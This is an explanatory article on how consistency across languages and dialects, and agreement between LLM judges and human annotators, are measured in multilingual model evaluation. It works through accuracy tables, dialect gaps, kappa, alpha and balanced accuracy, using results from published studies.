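# Consistency metrics for multilingual model evaluation: agreement with humans, stability across languages and robustness to dialect

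## Languages, varieties and the table of results behind every score

Consistency metrics for multilingual evaluation measure how evenly a language model performs across languages and dialects, and how closely its judgments match those of people. *MUBENCH* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google claimed support for more than 140 languages for its Gemma 3 model, and Alibaba claimed support for 119 languages and dialects for Qwen3. An evaluator who tests a model in all of its supported languages has too many results to take in at a glance, and so condenses them into a few summary scores, each a single number computed from the results for many languages or dialects.

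All of these scores come from the same kind of table. Each row is a test item, such as a multiple-choice question or an arithmetic problem. Each column is a language variety, a term for any distinct form of a language, whether standard or dialect. A cell holds 1 if the model answered that item correctly in that variety and 0 if it did not. Accuracy is the average of a column:

accuracy in variety v = number of 1s in column v ÷ number of items in column v

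The two tables below give invented results for two models on the same six items in three languages.

| Model A | English | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Item 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Item 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Item 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 66.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% |

| Model B | English | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
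| Item 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Item 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Item 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Item 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 66.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The bottom rows are identical, so the models tie on any score that uses only accuracies. They have the same level, or average accuracy, of 55.6%. They also have the same spread, which is how much accuracy differs between languages, regardless of level. The simplest measure of spread, the best column minus the worst, is 33.3 points for each model.

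The two models differ in the rows of their tables. Model A answers items 1 to 4 correctly in both English and Hindi. Model B also gets four right in each language, but only items 3 and 4 are right in both, and no row of its table has the same value in every column. If a user repeated the six English questions in Hindi, model A would get the same four right, while model B would miss two it had answered correctly and correctly answer two it had missed. Item-level consistency is the share of items on which a model gives the same answer in different languages. Evaluators need the answers themselves to measure it fully, because two 0s in the same row of a table of 1s and 0s may stand for the same wrong answer or for two different ones.

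Real models with similar or higher accuracy can also be less consistent across languages. In *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) tested 11 models on factual questions in 31 languages. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 34.4% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 34.0%, but the gap between best and worst language was 34.8 points for Gemini and 48.8 for GPT-4o. The smallest gap, 8.0 points, was for a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that averaged 2.5%, a score so low that it left little room for differences between languages. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam-style test, Han and colleagues found GPT-4o more accurate than Google's Gemma 3 27B but less consistent. Averaged over all pairs of languages, GPT-4o picked the same option in both languages 42.5% of the time, compared with 53.2% for Gemma. They put the questions to the two models in different formats, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

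### Who answers and who marks

A test item gets its 1 or 0 in several steps. Someone writes the item in the language, a model answers it, and a person or a program marks the answer. The model that answers is the system under test. A language model can also do the marking. An LLM judge is a language model that evaluators use to label or grade texts in place of a human annotator, mostly where a simple answer key is not enough, as with essays or chat replies.

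Sometimes the model being tested is the judge. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, had three models rate the toxicity of statements from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with those of human annotators. In a table of such results, an entry of 1 means that the model agreed with the humans. Accuracy is then raw agreement with people, without the correction for chance matches that kappa coefficients provide.

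When a judge marks another model's answers, its errors enter the table of results and look like differences between languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave automatic judges the same instructions and responses, professionally translated, in 23 languages. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judges' average score varied by about half a point between languages, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. Lower-resource languages, those with less text available for training, tended to get higher marks. With such a judge, a chatbot of equal quality in Hindi and French would look better in Hindi, and one that was worse in Hindi could get the same score in both. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that judges that pick the better of two answers did better in European languages than in Asian and African ones, and that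 most of them preferred an English answer to one in another language, regardless of which was right.

Scoring scripts that use no language model can also make mistakes. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) studied MGSM, a set of 250 school arithmetic problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. With a publicly available script that extracts the final number from a model's reply, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. The script expected English number formats, but French replies may use a comma as the decimal mark and a dot to separate thousands. A better script alone raised the French score to 90.0%. In Bengali, Gemma 3 27B often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals, and converting these in the script raised the model's accuracy from 45.2% to 86.4%.

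Formatting problems can lower English scores too. Hupkes and Bogoychev recorded 4.8% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on English questions because they could not get it to answer in a form their program could parse.

### Parallel items

Even with perfect marking, two columns are comparable only if their items are equally hard. Hupkes and Bogoychev had native speakers write questions about local topics in each language, and Tagalog had the second-highest average score of the 31 languages. They suspect that the Tagalog questions were easier. Parallel items, which have the same content in every language or variety, rule out that explanation. But most parallel sets start from English originals, so their content leans towards the English-speaking world.

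Some of these sets are large. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) gives figures for two commonly used sets. MMMLU, OpenAI's translation of an exam-style test, has 14,042 items across 57 subjects, and Belebele, a reading test, has about 900 items in each of 122 language variants. Human translators are expensive, and Han and colleagues instead used machine translation to put a dozen English tests into 61 languages. GPT-4o translated each item, translated the result back into English and scored how much of the meaning had survived. Items with low scores went through the process again. If the team removed an item in one language, they removed it in all the others, which keeps every row of the table complete.

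Many dialects have no translation system, so researchers convert standard text by rule. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos generated text in ten English dialects with Multi-VALUE, which rewrites standard American English using 189 linguistic features, and used a similar tool, Murre, for Finnish dialects. Such output may not closely resemble what dialect speakers write. For one column, a Bengali speaker from Dhaka put the sentences into casual speech, which software then transcribed. That column has 380 items, the ten English dialects have 799 each, and most other columns have 940. Averages can therefore differ between columns merely because they cover different items.

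Translation errors can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. One MGSM problem asks in English how many girls are not in the girl scouts, but Peter and colleagues found that the German version asks how many are, so a model that answers the German question correctly scores 0. After they corrected the faulty items and the marking script, GPT-5 scored 98.4% in French and 99.6% in English, which narrowed the gap from 17.6 points to 1.2. Their procedure somewhat favours that result, because they looked for faults mainly in items that most strong models failed, and then revised those items until models could solve them. This objection does not apply to the ten points that came from correcting the script alone. Gemma 3 27B still scored 91.2% in Bengali against 100% in English, so part of the gap may well be real for weaker models.

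Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, estimated the effect of ordinary translation errors on test scores. They took machine translations of three English tests into European Union languages, had language models mark the errors, and compared items with and without errors, controlling for whether the same model had answered the English original correctly. Models were 6 to 8 points less likely to answer correctly when an item contained an error. GPT-5.2, the annotator closest to the human experts, marked at least one error in 63% of the translated observations, which implies an overall loss of about 4.3 points (0.63 × 6.76). In one Slovenian item, the translation has metres where the English has feet, so the calculation no longer works. The result is a correlation, and intricate items may attract both translation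 errors and wrong answers, though the comparison with the English original guards against much of that.

Automatic checks miss some of these faults. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes an item whose Chinese text doesn't give readers enough information to reach the reference answer. The translation had kept every number but dropped a detail attached to one of them, so a program that compared the numbers in the two versions found no error.

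Other faults raise scores. Translating a question and its answer options separately can let grammatical gender reveal the correct option, a common problem according to *Recovered in Translation* (2026). A translated item may also keep traces of its English source that a model recognises, as *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* points out. When Hupkes and Bogoychev replaced human translations with machine ones, every model's average score fell, but scores in Russian, Swedish and Urdu tended to rise.

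Translation errors have little effect on model rankings because all the models face the same mistranslated items. Thellmann and colleagues estimated how the models would have scored without these errors, and the ranking hardly changed. Hupkes and Bogoychev found a rank correlation of 0.97 between the model rankings on human and on machine translations. Translation errors can affect spread and gap scores more, because these scores compare the columns of a single model and the mistranslated items differ from column to column.

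### Standard varieties, dialects and language clusters

Researchers decide which columns in a results table belong together and which one is the standard. No purely linguistic test separates a language from a dialect. Luxembourgish grew out of a Moselle-Franconian dialect, and linguists long saw it as a variety of German. Luxembourg established it in law in 1984, and it has been the national language since a constitutional reform in 2023. Most of the population barely knows its official spelling because schools do not teach it systematically. In *Variation is the Norm*, Lutgen, Plum and colleagues (2026) use this history to argue that both languages and dialects are cultural constructs. The technical literature also uses "dialect" loosely. The survey *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (2024) applies the word to national varieties and the speech of social groups as well.

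The term "variety" covers both languages and dialects, so using it avoids the dispute over which is which. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, define a variety as a population of texts distinguished by external facts, chiefly who produced them, in what social setting and in what period. By this definition, Scots is a variety whether it is counted as a dialect of English or a separate language, and the same is true of every form of Chinese.

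To compare related varieties, evaluators choose one as the baseline and call it the standard variety. They call the whole group a language cluster. *DIALECTBENCH* (Faisal, Ahia and colleagues, 2024) sorts 281 varieties into 40 clusters using Glottolog, a database of language family trees. It represents each cluster with a variety that has plenty of data, usually the one with the most speakers, and the choice can vary from task to task.

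A dialect gap is accuracy on the standard variety minus accuracy on a dialect, so it depends on which variety is chosen as the standard. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos used Cantonese as the standard for a Chinese cluster that also includes Chinese in simplified and in traditional characters. One of their models, NeMo, matched the human toxicity labels, sorted into three classes, on 57.4% of the items in Cantonese, 58.5% in simplified characters and 52.7% in traditional ones. With Cantonese as the standard, the gaps are −1.1 and +4.7 points, an average of 1.8. With simplified characters as the standard, they are +1.1 and +5.8, and the average nearly doubles to about 3.5.

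Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. The model Phi-3 scored 52.2% in Bokmål and 48.8% in Nynorsk, so its dialect gap is plus or minus 3.4 points depending on which one researchers choose as the standard. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos themselves doubt that a single standard makes sense for Norwegian, Kurdish or Sotho.

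## The three consistency scores proposed in 2024

In November 2024, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos proposed three scores for a language model that acts as a judge in many languages. One measures how well the model's ratings match people's, another how steady its accuracy is across standard varieties, and the third how little its accuracy changes between a standard variety and its dialects. They tested the scores on three small models that rated the toxicity of statements. Much stronger models have since replaced those models, so the results are now mainly useful for checking how the formulas behave.

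### From English statements to 60 varieties

The statements came from *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), an English data set of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, written by the language model GPT-3. About half are toxic and half benign. About 98% contain no slurs or profanity, so a reader has to recognise the toxic ones by their meaning. Three crowd workers rated each of the 792 statements in a test set from 1 (clearly benign) to 5 (very offensive or abusive).

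The workers often disagreed. Hartvigsen and colleagues sorted the harm ratings into non-toxic, ambiguous and toxic. All three workers' ratings fell in the same category for 55.2% of the statements, and at least two did for 93.4%. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.46. Two workers picked at random would therefore agree about 68% of the time, because they would always agree on the 55.2% and would agree one time in three on the 38.2% where exactly two of the three agreed.

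Faisal and colleagues started from 940 human-rated English statements and produced versions in 60 varieties, which they grouped into ten language clusters.

| How they obtained the text | Varieties |
|---|---|
| Original English | 1 |
| Machine translation from English | 25 |
| Rule-based conversion of English into dialects | 10 |
| Neural conversion of Finnish into dialects | 23 |
| One Bengali speaker, transcribed by software | 1 |

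The *Murre* toolkit generates the Finnish dialects with a character-level neural translation model. *Automatic Dialect Adaptation in Finnish and its Effect on Perceived Creativity* (Hämäläinen, Partanen and colleagues, 2020) describes the model. Each Finnish dialect statement therefore went through two automatic steps, from English to standard Finnish and then to the dialect, and either step could introduce errors.

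Some of the machine translations were probably poor. A revised version of the study, which Faisal and colleagues published in November 2025, includes quality estimates for the translation system they had used. The system scored 0.849 for Norwegian Bokmål, 0.612 for Chinese in simplified characters and 0.375 for Chinese in traditional characters (higher is better). When a GPT model revised the translations, both Chinese scores rose to about 0.85. Poor translations may therefore account for part of NeMo's 5.8-point drop from simplified to traditional characters in the 2024 results.

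The study reused the human ratings of the English originals for all 60 varieties, which assumes that a statement is equally offensive in each. For the 2025 version, two bilingual annotators rated 100 English statements and 100 machine-translated Bengali ones, and neither saw both versions of the same statement. The ratings averaged 2.51 for English and 2.46 for Bengali, which supports the assumption for standard Bengali, at least on average. The assumption may be less safe for dialects, because when Hämäläinen, Partanen and colleagues had people rate computer-generated poems, the ratings tended to drop as the dialect moved further from standard Finnish.

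The judges were Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, Cohere's Aya-23 and NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter version of Mistral NeMo. Faisal and colleagues prompted each model to rate a statement's toxicity from 1 to 5, identify any target group, and report how much the dialect wording had affected its judgment. The models had to reply in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read.

The models' instructions reserved a 2 for "minor slurs or casual insults", a 4 for explicit hate speech or strong language, and a 5 for threats, incitement to violence or severe hate speech. These definitions fit the statements poorly, because almost none of the statements contain slurs, and the human scale had no such definitions. A model that followed its instructions could give a low rating to a polite but demeaning statement that people had rated 4 or 5. The human labels may also measure something slightly different,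 because Faisal and colleagues describe them as "toxicity intent" scores, while Hartvigsen and colleagues asked about the writer's intent and the statement's harm in separate questions. Both mismatches can reduce agreement with people even when a model interprets a statement correctly.

### The formulas and the results

Accuracy here means agreement with the human label, with both ratings sorted into three classes of severity. The first score averages this accuracy over all the varieties:

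LLM-human consistency = sum of the accuracies in all varieties ÷ number of varieties

NeMo's accuracy ranges from 27.1% in Northern Sotho to 63.5% in standard English and averages 48.48% across all 60 varieties. The average weights every variety equally, and 24 of the 60 are Finnish.

The second score uses one standard variety from each cluster:

multilingual consistency = 1 − variance of accuracy across the standard varieties

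To find the variance, an evaluator takes each accuracy's distance from the average, squares it, and averages the squares. Suppose a model is 60% accurate in one language and 40% in another. Each accuracy is 0.10 from the average of 0.50, so both squares are 0.01. The variance is therefore 0.01, and the score is 0.99, or 99%.

The third score compares each dialect with the standard variety of its cluster:

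dialectal consistency = 1 − average of |accuracy on the standard variety − accuracy on the dialect|

The formula uses absolute differences, so a dialect that scores 5 points above the standard variety lowers the consistency score as much as one that scores 5 points below it. Phi-3 scored 63.9% on standard English and lower on all ten dialects, with a dialect average of 61.7%. The average difference is therefore 2.2 points, and the consistency score is 97.8%.

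Faisal and colleagues reported these overall results, in percent:

| Score | NeMo | Aya-23 | Phi-3 | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-human | 48.48 | 49.14 | 49.83 | 49.15 |
| Multilingual | 98.75 | 99.81 | 99.60 | 99.39 |
| Dialectal | 91.75 | 98.50 | 98.40 | 96.22 |

NeMo's dialectal score depends on how the dialects are weighted: the same paper gives 94.0 when each cluster counts equally.

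### Ranking the three scores

From these averages, Faisal and colleagues concluded that "the weakest area is LLM-human agreement, followed by dialectal consistency". The averages do fall in that order, but the three scores are on different scales. The human-agreement score measures the level of agreement directly, the multilingual score subtracts a squared quantity from 1, and the dialectal score subtracts an unsquared one. A 20-point difference between two languages lowers the multilingual score by 1 point, as in the example above, while the same difference between a standard variety and its only dialect lowers the dialectal score by 20 points.

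The multilingual score cannot fall below 75%. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 0.25, which occurs when a model gets everything right in half of the languages and everything wrong in the other half. The score is then 75%. If a model's average accuracy, which measures its agreement with people, is below 75%, its multilingual score will therefore be higher than its accuracy, however unevenly it performs across languages. This was bound to happen for all three models, which averaged below 50%.

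The dialectal score has a similar limit. A model with 50% accuracy on the standard variety can lose at most 50 points on a dialect, so it still scores 50% even if it misrates every dialect statement. A judge that gave every statement in every variety the same rating would score 100% on both the multilingual and the dialectal score, provided all varieties contain the same statements. Its agreement with people would depend only on how many statements people also gave that rating.

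Converting the multilingual and dialect scores into percentage points reverses their order. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, a typical distance between one language's accuracy and the average. For Phi-3 it is 6.3 points, compared with an average dialect difference of 1.6 points. The figures are 4.4 and 1.5 for Aya-23, and 11.2 and 8.3 for NeMo. All three models varied more between languages than between a standard variety and its dialects, although their multilingual scores look better. This is less certain for NeMo, because its two figures are fairly close and a standard deviation gives extra weight to large distances.

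The 2025 version replaced all three formulas. Faisal and colleagues now use the differences between ratings on the scale from 1 to 5. To score agreement with humans, they compare the model's rating of each statement in every variety with the human label, square the differences, average them over the varieties and take the square root. They then average over all statements, divide by 4, the largest possible difference, and subtract the result from 1. For the multilingual score, they replace the human label with the model's average rating across the standard varieties, and for the dialectal score, with its rating of the standard variety.

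The tests used 380 statements and five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a different version of NeMo. The last column gives the number of statements for which a model produced a readable rating in all 60 varieties.

| Model | LLM-human | Multilingual | Dialectal | Statements used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.2 | 91.0 | 90.8 | 380 |
| NeMo | 68.6 | 85.9 | 87.9 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 82.7 | 83.3 | 324 |
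| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.7 | 82.3 | 83.1 | 380 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.1 | 85.2 | 83.2 | 13 |

Every model still scores lowest on agreement with people, and this time the comparison with the dialectal score is fair. GPT-4.1's ratings were typically 1.7 steps from the human label but only 0.4 steps from its own rating of the standard variety. Independent work on *RTP-LX*, a data set of toxic prompts and outputs in 28 languages, had similar results. Ten models typically had acceptable accuracy but agreed poorly with human judges on a prompt's overall toxicity.

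The multilingual score still has an advantage. On a scale of 1 to 5, the typical distance between ratings and their average is at most 2, which happens when half the ratings are 1 and half are 5. Dividing that distance by 4 therefore keeps the score at 50% or above. Dividing by 2 instead would lower Qwen's multilingual score from 82.3 to 64.6, barely above its 62.7 for agreement with people. GPT-4.1's would fall to 82.0, still well above its 57.2 for agreement with people. The gap between stability across languages and agreement with people is clear for GPT-4.1, but for some of the other models it largely depends on the divisor.

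A low score for agreement with people also partly reflects disagreement among the people themselves. The crowd workers agreed with one another only about two times in three, so no judge could match all of them. The 2025 abstract no longer ranks the three scores, though Faisal and colleagues still call agreement with human judgments the most persistent challenge.

### Three bins or five

Human labels in this data can be fractions because they average several people's ratings, while a model gives a whole number. Before computing accuracy, Faisal and colleagues sorted both into bins, or ranges of ratings that count as the same answer. They reported accuracy with three bins and with five, and the overall scores from 2024 use three. If three bins divide the scale into equal thirds, ratings of 1 and 2 share the lowest bin, so a model that answers 1 when the human label is 2 counts as correct. With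 five bins, the same answer would usually count as wrong.

In standard English, NeMo scored 63.5% with three bins and 44.4% with five. The model's replies are the same in both cases. Averaging the published accuracies over the varieties shows what five bins would do to the LLM-human scores:

| Model | Three bins | Five bins |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 49.8% | 32.0% |
| Aya-23 | 49.1% | about 25% |
| NeMo | 48.5% | 30.5% |

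With three bins, the models are within 1.4 points of one another and Aya-23 is second. With five, Aya-23 is last by more than 5 points. The number of bins can also change the gap between dialects and standard English. On the ten English dialects with three bins, Phi-3 scores an average of 2.2 points below standard English and Aya-23 2.3 points below. With five bins, the gaps are 5.6 points for Phi-3 and 2.5 for Aya-23.

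The labels also depend on where the bins begin and end. In the 2025 version, Faisal and colleagues give an example with five bins. The first holds only average ratings of exactly 1, and the second holds everything above 1 up to 2. If two people rate a statement 1 and a third rates it 2, the average is 1.33 and the label becomes 2. A model that answers 1 then counts as wrong, even though it agrees with the majority. The general formula printed next to this example produces steps of 0.8 instead of 1, so another team using the formula could get different labels from the same ratings.

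Five bins capture some differences in severity that three bins lose, but with five bins a near miss, such as 1 for 2, counts as much as 1 for 5. The distance-based scores of 2025 largely avoid this problem because they penalize a near miss less than a large error. However, rounding human averages up still makes the labels more severe, which disadvantages a judge that generally gives low ratings.

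### Unreadable replies

Models did not always reply in the required format, and Faisal and colleagues computed accuracy only from the replies their program could read. In English, all three models followed the format more than 92% of the time. In Bengali, NeMo's share of readable replies was 46.5 percentage points lower than the best model's, so it was at most 53.5%. In Sotho, the gap was 49 points.

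NeMo nevertheless had the highest accuracy in standard Bengali, at 60.9%, compared with 46.3% for Aya-23 and 41.4% for Phi-3. Faisal and colleagues suspect that the smaller number of scored examples made NeMo look better than it was. If unreadable replies counted as wrong, and standard Bengali had the same share of them as the whole cluster, NeMo's accuracy would be at most 32.6% (0.535 × 60.9). The other two models would also lose points, depending on how many of their replies were unreadable.

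Whether unreadable replies should count as failures depends on the purpose. They are failures for someone who wants to use the model as a judge, because that person has to deal with them. A researcher who wants to know whether the model understands Bengali learns little from a missing bracket in the output. Whatever the purpose, leaving these replies out means that the columns are no longer fully parallel.

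The 2025 version simplified the reply to a single label and computed the consistency scores only from statements with a readable rating in all 60 varieties. This restores the parallel comparison but can discard most of the data. Only 61 of the 380 statements remained for NeMo, and only 13 for Gemma. NeMo's replies were readable 89% of the time, so if the failures had been spread at random, fewer than one statement would be expected to remain (380 × 0.89^60 ≈ 0.35). The failures must therefore have been concentrated on certain statements, and the 61 that remained may be unusually easy to rate or to answer in the right format.

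## Agreement between an LLM judge and human annotators

The 2024 LLM-human score is percentage agreement averaged over many language varieties. Percentage agreement is the share of items on which the judge and a human annotator chose the same label. It counts slight and serious mismatches equally and doesn't correct for matches that occur by chance. Chance matters most when one label is much more common than the others. If annotators label 95 of 100 replies safe, a judge that labels every reply safe regardless of content agrees with them 95% of the time.

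### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, measures how far two raters agree beyond what their label frequencies would produce by chance:

chance agreement = judge's share × annotator's share for each label, added up over the labels

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose an evaluator checks a safety judge on 100 replies in each of two languages:

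| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and annotator both choose "safe" | 45 | 85 |
| Judge and annotator both choose "unsafe" | 45 | 5 |
| Only the annotator chooses "unsafe" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the judge chooses "unsafe" | 5 | 5 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In language A, both raters label half the replies safe, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In language B, both label 90% of the replies safe, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

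Part of this drop reflects a real weakness, because the judge caught 45 of the 50 unsafe replies in language A and only 5 of the 10 in language B. The rest comes from the label frequencies, which would lower kappa even for a judge that correctly labels 90% of unsafe replies and 90% of safe ones in both languages. With 50 unsafe replies in 100, that judge's kappa is 0.80. With 10 unsafe replies, it catches 9 and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 safe ones. Agreement is still 90%, but chance agreement rises to 75.6% and kappa falls to 0.59. Differences in kappa between languages can therefore reflect how common each label is as well as how accurate the judge is. Label frequencies can differ because the tested models behave worse in one language or because the evaluator chose different items.

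*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts on replies with their verdicts on translations of those replies. It used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works for any number of raters, even if some labels are missing, and can count a near miss as a smaller disagreement. When Cohere's Command A judged whether replies to requests for advice were refusals, its verdicts matched 99.89% of the time, yet alpha was 0.00 because hardly any reply was a refusal. For requests about violence and crime, where refusals were common, its verdicts matched less often (95.97%), but alpha was 0.91. GPT-4o mini gave all the advice replies the same refusal label, which leaves alpha undefined.

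### Comparing judges when label frequencies differ

Vishnubhotla and colleagues report percentage agreement alongside alpha, and consider a judge reliable only where both are high. Reporting both shows when one label dominates, but it does not make scores comparable between languages with different label frequencies.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends a measure that does not depend on these frequencies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe replies that the judge labels unsafe and the share of safe replies that it labels safe. The judge that labels 90% of each kind correctly scores 90% in both languages, whatever the mix of safe and unsafe replies. In the table above, balanced accuracy is 90% for language A and 72% for language B, where the lower score reflects the unsafe replies that the judge missed.

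The choice of measure can decide which judge an evaluator picks. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 replies, of which 8.3% broke the rules. The stricter judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless replies, while the more lenient one caught 57% and cleared 92%. The lenient judge scores higher on percentage agreement (90% to 85%) and on kappa (0.42 to 0.38, calculated from the published counts), but the stricter judge scores higher on balanced accuracy (81% to 75%).

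Collot and colleagues prefer the stricter judge because it shows differences between models more clearly. The difference a judge reports between two models equals the true difference multiplied by the judge's catch rate minus its false alarm rate. If one model truly breaks the rules 10 percentage points more often than another, the stricter judge reports a difference of about 6.1 points and the lenient one about 4.9. In 100,000 simulated cases, choosing a judge by balanced accuracy led to the one that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for percentage agreement. The simulation did not include kappa, and it drew catch rates and false alarm rates at random from between 0 and 100%, so many of the simulated judges were worse than any an evaluator would consider.

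Balanced accuracy can hide errors that matter when comparing languages. Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsafe replies in one language and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones, while in another language the figures are 80% and 10%. Balanced accuracy is 85% in both. If 10% of the replies in each language are unsafe, the judge flags 27% of replies in the first language and 17% in the second, a ten-point gap even though the true rates are equal. Evaluators can avoid this problem by publishing the catch rate and the false alarm rate separately for each language.

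Another option is to match the samples, so that each language contributes the same number of safe and unsafe replies. This removes differences in kappa that arise because annotators found more unsafe replies in one language than in another. However, the replies can be matched only after people have labelled them, and Collot and colleagues object that discarding the surplus wastes expensive labels. In language B, a balanced sample would keep only 20 of the 100 replies.

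### Graded scores

Weighted kappa, unlike ordinary kappa, gives partial credit when two ratings are close on the scale. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, compared GPT-4o's labels with those of 18 bilingual annotators on a sample of 3,000 replies. Kappa was 0.64, and weighting raised it to 0.67. The paper concludes that many of the disagreements were borderline cases, but such a small rise is weak support for that.

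Rank correlation compares only the order in which two raters place the items. Spearman's rho is the correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's tau is the number of item pairs that the raters put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, a tau of 0.76 means that the raters order 88% of pairs the same way.

An LLM judge can rank answers in much the same order as a human annotator but still give them the wrong scores. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash and a human annotator scored the same 1,238 answers on four criteria. On one criterion, rho was 0.88, but the two gave the same score only 22% of the time. Gemini's average score was 1.56 and the annotator's was 0.77. Weighted kappa was 0.26 because it counts such a shift as disagreement. On that criterion, the judge could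 help rank answers within Igbo, but its high scores could distort a comparison with other languages.

### People as the yardstick

Researchers first measure how well human annotators agree with each other, then use that as the baseline for the judge. A kappa of 0.50 looks poor on its own, but if two people reach only 0.50 on the same items, a judge that reaches 0.50 with a person agrees with that person about as well as another person would.

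Researchers often use Fleiss' kappa when there are three or more annotators. For each item, they calculate the share of annotator pairs that agree, then average these shares over all items to get observed agreement. To get chance agreement, they square each label's share of all ratings and add up the squares. The rest of the formula is the same as for Cohen's kappa. For the crowd workers' toxicity ratings, the observed agreement of 68% and the kappa of 0.46 imply a chance agreement of about 41%. Fleiss' kappa is a single figure for the whole group, so it does not show whether one careless annotator caused most of the disagreement.

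Annotators agree with each other more in some languages than in others, so the human level that a judge is compared with also varies. In *Word Similarity Datasets for Indian Languages* (2026), annotators' Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.76 in Tamil to 0.89 in Urdu. A judge that reached 0.75 in both languages would be almost at the human level in Tamil and clearly below it in Urdu. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the scores that nine annotators gave to 300 replies had an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs of annotators. With agreement that close, any large gap between the judge's scores and the annotators' would mostly be due to the judge.

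Researchers often compare the judge with the annotators' combined verdict, which makes the judge look better. Suppose three annotators each choose the right one of two labels 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 68% of items. The majority verdict is right about 90% of the time, so a judge that is also right 80% of the time matches it on about 74% of items. The judge seems to agree with people more than they agree with one another, although it is no more accurate than they are. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) suggests this explanation for its own results. Overall, people agreed with one another 91.6% of the time and the judge agreed with them 89.9% of the time, but the judge's agreement rate was slightly higher than theirs on the more subjective criteria. A fairer test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares both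 that person and the judge with the remaining annotators.

With a single annotator, there is no measure of how often humans agree with each other, and so no baseline for the judge's agreement with them. A mismatch may be the judge's error, the annotator's error or a reasonable difference of opinion. A careless annotator in one language can also make the judge look worse in that language than in others.

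### How often researchers check, and what they find

Many researchers use LLM judges in languages where nobody has compared the judges with people. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers from the ACL Anthology. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, two checked only whether the judge was consistent with itself, and eight did neither. Three of those eight used judges on lower-resource languages, including Nepali and Yorùbá. Another team built a judge for dialogues in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. The review searched only titles and abstracts in the Anthology up to November 2025, so it may have missed relevant work.

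Agreement between LLM judges and human annotators depends on the task. Judges' grades for science exam answers in English and German had a correlation of 0.95 with experts' grades. For translations from English into four Indian languages, the rank correlation was between 0.27 and 0.52. In a study of misgendering, GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators had a kappa of 0.42 on whether a text assumed someone's gender and 0.03 on the text's quality.

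The table also includes one of the largest studies of Indian languages. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, tested 30 models in ten languages, with 20 questions per language that native speakers had written. Three annotators and GPT-4 each judged 21,690 pairs of answers, choosing the better answer or a tie. They also rated 2,880 single answers for language, quality and invented content. These are the average Fleiss' kappas:

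| Task and type of question | People with one another | GPT-4 with people |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers, all questions | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Comparing two answers, cultural questions | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Comparing two answers, other questions | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Rating one answer, all questions | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Rating one answer, cultural questions | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Rating one answer, other questions | 0.49 | 0.37 |

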